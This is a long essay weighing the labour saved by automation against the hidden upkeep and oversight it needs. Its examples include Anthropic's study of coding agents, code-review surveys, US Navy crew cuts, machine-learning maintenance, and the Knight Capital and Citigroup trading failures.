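Commits are a poor measure of useful work, because an engineer can split one change into five commits and an agent can write code that nobody needs. Anthropic acknowledges that more code does not mean better code or better business results, IT之家 reports. But output also rose in jobs where useful work is easier to recognise, with lawyers processing more contracts and sales staff closing more deals. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, reports that one account manager estimated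 Claude had automated about 20% of routine tasks, and that another employee used the time saved to hold 30% more client meetings. Demand for Anthropic's products also grew rapidly, which would make deals easier to close even without agents.

The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, to separate the effect of agents from the company's growth. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They then compared each engineer's output across months, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters produced significantly more code after they started using agents.

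This rules out the explanation that more productive engineers chose to use agents, and it removes any growth that affected all engineers equally. It cannot rule out that engineers adopted agents when they had more code to write, for example at the start of a new project. The researchers acknowledge that adoption was not random. Engineers who did not adopt agents at a company that makes coding agents may also have had unusual jobs, in which agents were of little use.

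More code would be a doubtful benefit if much of it had to be thrown away. The researchers therefore compared code written by agents with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no significant difference in the share deleted within 90 days or the share explicitly reversed. They also looked at other signs of trouble, including deletions made to fix bugs, notes about unfinished work and tests that fail unpredictably.

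This is more reassuring than the results for Cursor, partly because the comparison is closer and the agents are newer. But engineers choose which code to hand to an agent, and if they keep the difficult parts for themselves, equal reversal rates could hide a difference in quality. Some faults also take longer than 90 days to appear, and people are less likely to delete bad code if nobody has read it closely. Even if the quality is the same, a team that writes five times as much code and still reverses 2% of it has five times as many mistakes to find and undo.

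### Criticism of the Anthropic study

Anthropic sells the agents it studied and benefits if other companies believe the agents raise output. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, Bot Mutiny reports, noting that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November 2026. The company published no raw data, so outsiders cannot check the results. Its staff are also unusually skilled with AI and have early access to new models.

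Some of the study's findings do not serve Anthropic's interests, such as how much the agents wait and how much text they produce that nobody can read. These figures are more credible than those for gains in output because Anthropic has less reason to exaggerate them, although some readers may take them as signs of how powerful the agents are.

The company's workforce tripled within a year, so the study does not show a fall in total labour, but hiring did change. Junior employees' share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI. Managers now look more for judgement and the ability to work independently.

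Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts. This would make oversight more expensive, because it takes experience to recognise code that looks right but isn't. For example, one engineer in Anthropic's 2025 study described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have. A company that saves on junior staff may later have to pay more for experienced reviewers, or train them without the routine tasks that earlier engineers learned from.

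### Releasing code without review

Many developers don't always review AI-generated code. In a 2025 survey by Cloudsmith, a software package management company, 67% of developers who use AI reviewed the generated code before every release to users. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers published in January 2026 by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. In that survey, 38% said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than code written by colleagues.

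Both companies profit from concern about unchecked code. Their surveys also covered individual developers, so they do not measure the share of firms that allow agents to release changes without human approval. A developer who commits code unchecked may work at a firm where a colleague must approve it later. A firm may also require approval for every change but get little from it if reviewers approve long changes without reading them.

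Skipping a review can be sensible. A ten-minute review at $60 an hour costs $10, so if one change in a hundred is faulty, the review is worth doing under Deming's rule only when a fault costs more than $1,000. A mistake in a chart that one researcher uses for an afternoon costs far less, and Anthropic's engineers gladly handed such code to Claude. A mistake in a payment system can cost far more, especially now that attackers can use AI to find security flaws. Firms could therefore save most of the reviewing time without much risk by deciding which kinds of change need review, provided that agents cannot classify their own changes.

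## Keeping the automation working

An automated system needs upkeep for as long as it is in use, but this work is easy to leave out of a decision to automate. Most of it comes later, is often paid for by another department, and can usually be postponed. Buyers of warships concentrate on the purchase price, but about 70% or more of a ship's lifetime cost comes after the purchase, according to *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal programmes for Congress.

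An organisation that postpones upkeep looks more efficient at first. The hypothetical office spends 320 hours a month on upkeep, the work of two people. Suppose it cuts one of the two posts, and the exception rate then rises by half a percentage point a month because nobody updates the system in time. Each percentage point adds about 98 hours of work a month, so the cut saves time in each of the first three months, and a first-quarter report would show a saving. From the fourth month, the extra work exceeds the hours saved, and by the end of the sixth the office has lost more hours in total than it saved.

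Neglecting later costs can also hold automation back. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003) found that tight budgets for new ships encouraged the US Navy to reuse older equipment instead of developing technology that would have saved labour for decades.

### The hidden factory

In *The Hidden Factory*, a 1985 Harvard Business Review article, Jeffrey Miller and Thomas Vollmann observed that overhead had been growing as a share of American manufacturing costs while direct labour, the work of people who make the product, had been shrinking. Managers kept cutting direct labour and paid less attention to the planners, inspectors, engineers and clerks who supported it.

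Miller and Vollmann argued that support costs depend more on the number of transactions a factory carries out than on how much it produces. Martin, an accounting professor, lists four kinds of transaction in a summary of their article. Logistical transactions include ordering, moving and shipping materials. Balancing transactions match materials, labour and capacity to demand. Quality transactions include inspection, rework and training, and change transactions include revisions to designs, schedules and standards. A plant that makes a million bolts in a thousand varieties needs many more of these transactions than one that makes a million identical bolts. Automation can therefore add to support work if it lowers the cost of variety and the plant responds by making more varieties.

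Banker, Potter and Schroeder (1995), in *An Empirical-Analysis of Manufacturing Overhead Cost Drivers*, tested the argument in 32 plants that made electronics, machinery and car components. Overhead was strongly related to their measures of transactions, which explained more of the differences in overhead between plants than production volume did. But two of their four measures counted purchasing, planning and quality staff, whose wages are normally part of overhead, so part of the relationship is built into the measures. Another measure, the number of engineering changes, does not have this problem.

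Overhead's share can rise without any growth in support work. If a factory has 80 machine operators and 20 support staff and then automates 60 of the operators' jobs, support rises from 20% of the workforce to 50%, even though no support staff were added. The long-run figures also vary more than the article suggests. Martinez (2002) summarises Boer and Jeter's study of US census data from 1899 to 1987. Production labour peaked at about 20% of sales and began to decline around 1950, when overhead began to rise. The changes were gradual, and in some industries overhead stayed constant or fell.

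Head counts are more informative than shares. Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School traced how the Italian gunmaker Beretta's manufacturing systems changed over five centuries. *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) gives Jaikumar's figures for the smallest workable plant under each system. The last column shows the number of support staff per machine.

| System, and year Beretta adopted it | Line workers | Support staff | Machines | Support staff per machine |
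|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine tools, 1810 | 40 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Interchangeable parts, 1860 | 130 | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Scientific management, 1928 | 240 | 60 | 150 | 0.4 |
| Statistical process control, 1950 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 0.7 |
| Numerically controlled machines, 1976 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Computer-integrated manufacturing, 1987 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.7 |

Each machine needed more support as programs took over its control, and support staff went from none to two-thirds of the workforce. But the number of support staff fell by 80% after 1950 because the plant needed far fewer machines. Productivity also trebled with each of the last two changes. If productivity means output per person, the 30 workers in 1987 could make about 90% as much as the 300 in 1950. These are round figures from one company, and support staff include planners and engineers as well as repairers. The figures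 still show how Miller and Vollmann could be right about the share of support work even in a factory where automation saved a great deal of labour.

### Similar machines, different staffing

In *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), Jaikumar compared 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States with 60 in Japan. Such a system links several computer-controlled machine tools so that they can switch between different parts with little manual work. The two countries had similar machines, but the average Japanese system made 93 kinds of part, while the average American one made ten. The Japanese systems were in use 84% of the time, compared with 52% for the American ones. Eighteen of the Japanese systems ran unattended for part of the day, and none of the American ones did.

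Jaikumar attributed the gap to management and skills. Engineers made up more than 40% of the workforce at the Japanese companies and 8% at the American ones, and the Japanese engineers stayed with a system after installation to improve it. This suggests that a plant needs fewer people standing by to handle stoppages if it pays engineers to remove the causes.

*FMS in Use* (Tchijov, 1989) found the same variation in a larger database of 799 flexible systems in 26 countries. On average, Japanese companies cut their staff by a factor of 6, American companies by 4.7, and British and West German companies by 2.3 to 2.5. American and West German systems had the most similar spread of technical complexity, yet American companies kept about 21% of their former staff and West German companies kept at least 40%.

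Upkeep is only one possible reason that personnel cuts differed between countries. The averages do not separate operators from maintenance staff, and companies that already had few staff had fewer people to cut. American companies replaced about eight old machines with each new one, while their competitors replaced three or four, so the American companies probably had more operators to begin with. Their systems also cost more, averaging $11.7 million compared with $6.5 million in West Germany. Even the countries with the smallest reductions cut personnel by more than half.

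### Smaller crews in the US Navy

The US Navy cut the crews of its ships and later spent more on maintenance. In October 2001 it began optimal manning, an initiative to run surface ships with fewer sailors. After pilot tests on one cruiser and one destroyer, it extended the changes to the rest of both classes in 2004. Between 2001 and 2009 the average enlisted crew fell from 342 to 291 on cruisers and from 290 to 240 on destroyers, according to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010).

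The Navy concluded in 2010 that the cuts had harmed its ships' readiness, and began to restore the crews. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) compared costs at the start of the initiative with those in 2015 and found that higher maintenance costs had offset the savings on personnel. Pendleton, a GAO director, gave the Senate the figures for each class of ship in *Navy Readiness* (2017). The table shows the changes in annual cost per ship, in millions of 2015 dollars. The last column divides the personnel saving by the increase in maintenance costs.

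| Ship class | Personnel | Maintenance | Total | Share of the maintenance increase that would cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | +12.0 | 6% |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | +8.7 | 6% |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | +3.9 | 73% |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | +9.6 | no saving |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | +26.4 | 36% |

Smaller crews can raise maintenance costs because sailors do much of the routine work, such as cleaning, painting and small repairs. If they have no time for it, a shipyard has to do a larger repair later. The Navy seems to have accepted this explanation, since DODBuzz (2014) reported that the Navy planned to put more maintenance sailors back on board to reduce the cost and time of shipyard work.

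The remaining sailors also worked longer. A 2014 Navy study found that they did 90 hours of productive work a week, although the Navy's planning standard allowed for 70. Training and other duties brought their time on duty to 108 hours. Sailors receive no overtime pay, so the extra hours did not appear in the personnel budget. Some of the labour that the Navy appeared to save was still being done by the remaining sailors.

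### How much of the Navy's cut was automation

The Navy case is better evidence about cutting staff than about automation. On the pilot ships, the Navy tried to use technology more effectively, but it also changed who kept watch. For example, it stopped posting lookouts on both sides of the ship in ordinary conditions and combined several watch positions into one.

At the same time, the Navy changed the formulas that convert a ship's workload into a number of sailors. It raised the standard working week from 67 to 70 hours. It cut the allowance for fatigue, interruptions and similar delays from 20% of working time to between 2% and 8%, and the allowance for fetching and returning tools and manuals from 30% to 15%. GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the analysis its own rules required. Officials said they had changed the standards to lower the calculated requirements to the number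 of positions the Navy was already funding. They also cited a study of the working week, but it covered a single ship and included a warning against applying its results to other ships.

GAO did not separate the effects of the pilot tests from those of the new formulas, but the formulas could explain much of the reduction. For a fixed amount of work, raising the week from 67 to 70 hours reduces the number of sailors a ship needs by about 4%, and cutting the allowance for delays reduces it by another 10–15%. Together, these changes lower the requirement by 14–19%, before the cut in time for fetching tools. The total requirement fell by 20–21%. The formulas' real effect was probably smaller, because the allowances don't apply to all work on a ship, but the Navy could have made a large part of the reduction without installing any machines.

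Officials also blamed longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not isolate the effect of smaller crews. The Navy had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017 but kept about 100 deployed throughout, so each ship spent more of its time deployed, on average. The Navy also postponed repairs to meet demand and cut staff at the shore centres that helped crews with maintenance. Costs kept rising for most classes after the Navy had begun to restore crews. This could mean either that crew size mattered little or that neglected ships take years to recover.

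These doubts matter more for some ship classes than for others. On cruisers and destroyers, the personnel saving disappears if smaller crews caused 6% of the extra maintenance. On amphibious assault ships, it disappears only if they caused nearly three-quarters of it. The personnel figures also understate the original saving, since the Navy had restored some sailors by 2015. If each sailor cost $100,000 a year, the 51 sailors missing from the average cruiser in 2009 would have saved about $5 million. Smaller crews would then have to account for 40% of the later increase in maintenance to cancel the saving. Pendleton told the Senate that the ships' decline had contributed to cost increases that outweighed any savings, and GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) said the experiment "backfired". That is probably right for cruisers and destroyers, but less certain for carriers and amphibious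 assault ships.

### Why nobody saw the damage sooner

In 2010, after six years of smaller crews across cruisers and destroyers, GAO found no clear decline in the results of ship inspections. Inspectors judged only one ship unfit for sustained combat between 2003 and 2007, then three in 2008 and three in 2009, too few to establish a trend. Serious accidents showed no trend either. Sailors insisted that their ships were deteriorating, and said inspections might miss it because the ships received more labour than usual beforehand. A crew could prepare its ship for inspection alone before the cuts, but afterwards it needed people from other ships and from shore.

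CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, found a growing backlog of maintenance, mostly low-priority tasks for the ship's own crew. Such tasks are the easiest to postpone, and each one matters little until it causes a larger repair. A backlog may be the best early warning available. MIT Sloan advises managers looking for hidden work in their organisations to check maintenance logs for constant deferrals.

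The Navy was slow to recover. Between 2011 and 2016, 63% of maintenance periods for cruisers and destroyers overran, so the Navy lost the use of the equivalent of three ships a year. GAO's *Navy Maintenance* reports that the Navy expected to need four years to restore crew levels and 20 to improve its shipyards. After a new study of sailors' workload in 2018, the Navy raised the required crew of its main destroyer class by 32 people, or about 10%.

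The Navy also tried to design ships that needed less labour, which is a better test of automation. For a planned destroyer called the DD(X), engineers assigned each task on board to people, software or hardware, whichever cost least. In 2003 the Navy aimed for a crew 60–70% smaller than that of the previous class, and GAO estimated that this could save $18 billion over the life of 32 ships. That is roughly $16 million per ship per year over 35 years. The Navy built only three, so that total can never be checked. GAO found that the crews of other new classes grew as the Navy learned how to operate them, which suggests caution about early estimates.

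### Machine-learning systems that fail quietly

A machine-learning system, which learns its task from examples, can get worse even when all its parts work as designed. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google drew attention to this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now but create more later. They argued that learning systems accumulate this debt especially fast, because they have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software and several of their own.

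A model can become less accurate even when it isn't being used, because the world changes after training. For example, a model that learned to recognise fraud from last year's payments will miss the new methods fraudsters use this year.

Another problem is that changing one input to a machine learning model changes the best weight for each of the others. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They describe a company that moves to a new product numbering scheme but leaves the old numbers in its database to ease the transition. The model uses both. A year later, someone who doesn't know about the model deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for older products go wrong.

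Ordinary software often stops with an error when a number it needs is missing. A model usually returns a prediction anyway, so the company learns of the problem only from output checks or complaints. Checks on small samples are poor at detecting gradual change. Suppose the hypothetical office checks 200 cases a month and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The checks will find an average of four errors a month instead of two. But even at the old rate, four or more errors would turn up by chance in about one month out of seven, so one such month is weak evidence of a change. The office must either check more cases or wait several months to be sure.

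For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shreya Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who keep machine-learning systems running, in businesses from chatbots to finance. The engineers retrained models on recent data, some far more often than others. They kept older or simpler models ready in case the current one failed, and took turns on call. When retraining did not fix a model's mistake, they often added a rule to catch it. Adding a rule is quick, but somebody must later remember why it exists and check whether a new model still needs it. The engineers also complained of too many false alerts, as control-room operators do. Neither study measured the hours this work takes or compared them with the labour saved.

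### Maintaining AI agents

Most firms that use AI agents do not train the models behind them. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployed agents in detail for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that 70% relied on written prompts to existing models, without adjusting the models themselves. The model's developer retrains it and spreads the cost over all its customers. This removes much of the upkeep that Shankar's engineers described and makes automation worthwhile for firms that could not have afforded a machine-learning team.

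In exchange, the firm depends on a model it does not control. In October 2025 Anthropic withdrew the last version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a year after releasing it and with about two months' notice, so firms that used it had to move their agents to another model. A newer model is usually better on average but may fail at something the old one did reliably, such as producing a form in the exact layout another program expects. It may also follow instructions more literally, so that wording added to correct the old model's tendencies causes errors.

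A firm can find such problems before its customers do by running each new model on a test suite, a set of past cases with known good results. This takes little human time if a program can judge the results. But 74% of the practitioners in Pan's survey relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and people have to read the results again whenever the model changes. The suite also needs upkeep, because cases go out of date and the firm should add new failures as it finds them.

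Replacing a model can also reduce upkeep. If the new model no longer makes a particular mistake, the firm can delete the instructions and rules that guarded against it. Agents can do some of the maintenance, such as updating the code that connects them to other systems, but someone then has to check that work. Projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, also ended up with more complex code, which takes longer to maintain.

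### Upkeep per case

None of this evidence gives a typical number of hours for maintaining an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm replaces the model behind an agent twice a year. Each time, experts spend ten minutes on each of 200 test cases, or about 33 hours, and another 40 hours correcting instructions and connections to other software. Routine updates take eight hours a month. Upkeep then comes to about 243 hours a year, or 20 a month.

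Upkeep per case is U/N, the monthly upkeep hours divided by the number of cases. In the hypothetical office, automation saves about 20 minutes per case after subtracting the time spent on exceptions and output checks, but before subtracting the time spent on watching and upkeep. If the agent saves the same amount and needs no constant watching, whether it saves time overall depends almost entirely on the number of cases.

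| Cases a month | Upkeep per case | Net saving per case |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 minutes | −4 minutes |
| 60 | 20 minutes | 0 |
| 500 | 2.4 minutes | about 18 minutes |
| 5,000 | 14 seconds | nearly 20 minutes |

At 5,000 cases a month, tripling the upkeep would barely reduce the time the firm saves. At 50, the firm would do better to process the cases by hand, or to use a general-purpose agent without building anything that needs maintenance. A program that grades the test results would cut the 20 hours of monthly upkeep by about five and a half hours and lower the break-even point from 60 cases a month to about 44.

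These figures assume that upkeep stays the same as volume grows, which is reasonable if the additional cases are of the same kind. Miller and Vollmann's argument applies when the cases differ. A firm that finds agents easy to build may build 40 of them, each for a different task with 50 cases a month. At 20 hours each, the agents need 800 hours of upkeep and save 667 hours of other work. One agent that handled 2,000 similar cases would save the same 667 hours but need only 20 hours of upkeep. The firm can reduce upkeep by giving all 40 agents the same tools and instructions, but then one careless change can break all of them.

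## Preventing rare and fast failures in algorithmic trading

In share trading, one careless software change can cost hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. A firm may operate for decades without such a loss, and counts of staff or hours don't include these losses. But the losses, and the controls that firms buy to prevent them, still reduce the net saving from automation.

Traders used to decide when to send each order to an exchange, at what price and for how many shares. Algorithms now make many of these decisions. Some choose what to buy or sell, while others split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders and spread them out so that the trade moves the price less. A trading system can send hundreds of child orders a second, so nobody can approve each one.

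Automating trading creates other work for people. Engineers write, test and install the algorithms. Risk staff set limits on orders, monitoring desks watch for trouble during the day, and compliance staff look for signs of market abuse afterwards. Much of this work is manual. In November 2020, internal auditors at Citigroup tested 31 controls in one of its share-trading businesses, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a decision by one of Britain's two main financial regulators. People carried out 28 of the controls and software only three, and the auditors considered 61% of them effective. Reliable staff counts from before and after automation are hard to find, so the best evidence on trading concerns losses and the cost of controls.

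### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The trouble began with Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in its order router, the program that sends child orders to exchanges. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

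In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

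At 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each of them, because the counter no longer stopped it. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new position came from.

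Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in the roughly 45 minutes before the orders stopped. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with another trading firm the following July.

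The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. At $450 an hour, the money lost would have paid for about a million one-hour checks. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems needed limits.

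### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars, which created a $444 billion sell order across 349 stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives a minute-by-minute account.

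The trader checked the size of the order. But a data feed was unavailable, and the software used −1 in place of the index price, so the box the trader looked at showed −58 million. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible unless the trader scrolled down. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 of them as hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The other 646 were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block concerned the order's total value but showed no figure without the data feed. A final confirmation box showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

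The hard blocks had already stopped $248 billion. Citigroup's trading system rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest in small pieces scheduled across the day. As it sold, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. Eleven minutes after the pop-up appeared, the trader noticed an unexpected position on another screen, and cancelled the order about three minutes later. By then the system had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The error cost Citigroup $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

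Automatic controls stopped about $418 billion, or 94% of the order, and monitoring staff stopped none of it. Citigroup could never have found buyers for most of the amount the controls stopped. The desk that normally watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff were calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team used a system that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

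A hard block on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but its London desk had none. Citigroup added one there within eleven days of the incident, set at $4 billion. Such a block limits the damage from a mistaken order, but it is crude, since an order sixty times as large as the trader intended would still have passed.

Staff also have to maintain the limits. In March 2020, Citigroup's staff raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%, because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error two years later. In 2021 the firm switched off some checks that duplicated others, and a software bug disabled the check for repeated orders. That May, its system generated more than a million orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second, and the exchange noticed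 before Citigroup's staff did and cancelled them. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders in another part of the business had changed one limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval.

### What the rules require and what they cost

Both firms broke rules that regulators had introduced to prevent such failures. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The checks must reject orders that appear erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

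Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but its staff had mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so this oversight work gave the firm little protection.

The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016), is more detailed, and a version of it also applies in Britain. A firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. Whenever it is sending orders, it must monitor its algorithms in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds. It must also assess its own compliance every year, have enough skilled staff, run tests outside the live market, and record who made and who approved each important software change. National authorities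 have supervised these matters differently, and ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance in February to make them more consistent.

The SEC estimated in 2010 that its rule would cost 1,375 firms $114.4 million initially and $112.9 million a year afterwards. The annual figure is about $82,000 for each firm, including 175 hours of work. Several firms and industry groups objected that the technology alone would cost between $500,000 and more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that some firms would pay that much, but most already had nearly everything they needed.

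In *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025), the SEC estimated that complying with the rule takes each of 500 firms 160 hours a year. That adds up to 80,000 hours, or about 40 full-time jobs, and about $46 million a year including hardware and software. These figures leave out most of the engineering, testing and monitoring that trading firms would do anyway, so the total oversight work must be much larger.

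Firms now seem to have the most important controls. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all of them had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that failed could not leave the firm. New algorithms usually started with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. The weaknesses were mostly in the human work around the controls. Some firms tested too few market scenarios, had out-of-date policies, or had not decided who was responsible for a control. At some, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the people who built them.

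### What a faster stop is worth

The value of a control depends on how often a firm needs it and how much sooner it stops the loss. The table assumes that Knight's positions and losses grew at a constant rate over the 45 minutes. The last column spreads the loss over a hundred years, assuming that a firm of Knight's size has one such failure a century.

| Time until the orders stop | Unwanted positions | Loss | Average loss per year |
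|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 | $1,700 |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million | $102,000 |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million | $511,000 |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million | $4.6 million |

If Knight had connected the account's $2 million limit to the router, the limit would have stopped the orders within about a second, assuming a constant rate. The rate was probably lower at first, because the problem got worse when staff removed the new code from the other servers, but the limit would still have stopped the orders very early.

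The SEC estimates that these controls cost $82,000 a year. At that price, they are worth buying if they prevent a loss of this size more than once every 5,600 years. At $2 million a year, the break-even point is once every 230 years. Nobody knows how often such failures would happen without controls, but a large firm that often changes its software could easily have more than one every 230 years.

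Small firms have less to gain from controls. A firm that could lose at most $5 million would need to expect such a loss about once in 60 years to justify spending $82,000 a year on them. The SEC acknowledged that the costs might burden small and medium-sized firms more. But part of the damage from a trading failure falls on others. Knight's orders contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. A firm that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on controls.

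Most of the avoidable loss in the table comes after the first five minutes, when a person would have had time to act, so speed alone does not explain why automatic limits did better than human watchers. At both firms, people saw signs of trouble but tried to find the cause before stopping anything, whereas a limit stops orders without a diagnosis. Staff could do nearly as well if they had clear permission to use the kill switch whenever they saw a large position they could not explain. They may still hesitate, because a needless stop leaves customers' orders unfilled.

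Watchers are still useful as a backup because automatic limits can also fail, as Citigroup's did in 2021. If a trading system fails once a century, the automatic stop fails in one of ten such cases, and a watcher then always stops the orders within five minutes, the watcher saves an average of about $410,000 a year. This might pay for one or two people during trading hours, but only if they are far more reliable than the desks at Citigroup were.

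### Alerts about market abuse

Firms also have to check their trading for market manipulation. Surveillance software flags suspicious patterns, and compliance staff decide whether each alert needs further action. Under the EU standard, these alerts can arrive as late as the following day, so staff can work through them in a queue without the standby cover that a runaway algorithm requires.

The workload can still be heavy. At some firms the FCA reviewed, a few people were responsible for a large volume of alerts, and investigations took longer where procedures were unclear. The FCA did not publish the number of alerts or the share that were false, so the review does not show how much of this work is wasted. Some firms also reopened a random sample of closed alerts to check the decisions, which adds more oversight work.

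The European standard calls for firms to minimise both false alerts and missed cases, but reducing one usually increases the other. Compliance departments have good reason to tolerate many false alerts because missed cases can be expensive. The FCA fined Citigroup's brokerage £12.6 million for gaps in its surveillance, in a case separate from the 2022 trading error.

Too many alerts are also a problem on the trading desk. After an incident in November 2020, a Citigroup trader explained that the warning pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits, so traders were used to dismissing it well before May 2022. Citigroup's auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Reviewing the overrides weekly would have taken little time and might have shown that the warnings no longer worked.

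### Whether cheaper trading covers the cost

Algorithms have made trading cheaper for investors. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied how the New York Stock Exchange automated the publication of its price quotes in 2003. The change made algorithmic trading easier, and the exchange introduced it at different times for different stocks, so the researchers could separate the effect of algorithmic trading from other changes in the market. More algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell, especially for large companies.

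Even a small reduction in spreads saves investors a lot of money. At $200 billion a day, roughly the 2012 level, investors trade about $50 trillion of US shares a year. Knight's loss and the SEC's estimate of the annual cost of controls add up to about $573 million, or about a tenth of a cent per $100 traded. If every firm paid $2 million a year for controls, the total would rise to $3.2 billion, or about two-thirds of a cent per $100. In the early 2000s, the spread on large US stocks cost investors several cents per $100, so a modest reduction from algorithms would have covered even the higher figure.

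However, only part of what investors gain from a narrower spread is a saving in labour and other resources, and the rest is income that dealers lose. Hendershott and colleagues found that dealers' revenue per trade initially rose after the change, though, perhaps because few dealers yet had good algorithms.

Automation also created a new cost through races in which firms try to trade on outdated prices a few millionths of a second before their rivals. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), by Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, used London Stock Exchange records to estimate that these races cost investors about half a cent per $100 traded, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. The cost of the races is several times the SEC's estimate for controls and the Knight loss combined. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because algorithms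 can make trading cheaper overall even if the races reduce the gain.

For the market as a whole, controls and rare losses therefore probably cost less than automation saves. The SEC accepted that checking every order would slow trading and might reduce the number of willing buyers and sellers, and its estimate leaves out these costs. But they would have to be several times the estimated cost of controls to change the result. An individual firm should pay more to prevent a $460 million loss than the average annual loss suggests, because it cannot spread the loss over a century if the loss bankrupts it in a morning.

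## Totals for firms and for the people around them

Time saved in one part of a firm can be lost in another, so the best test of automation is to count the time saved and lost across the whole firm. Economists have come close to doing this for factories. For AI, most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and hardly any study includes the people outside the firm who also have to deal with the results.

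### New machines in American valve plants

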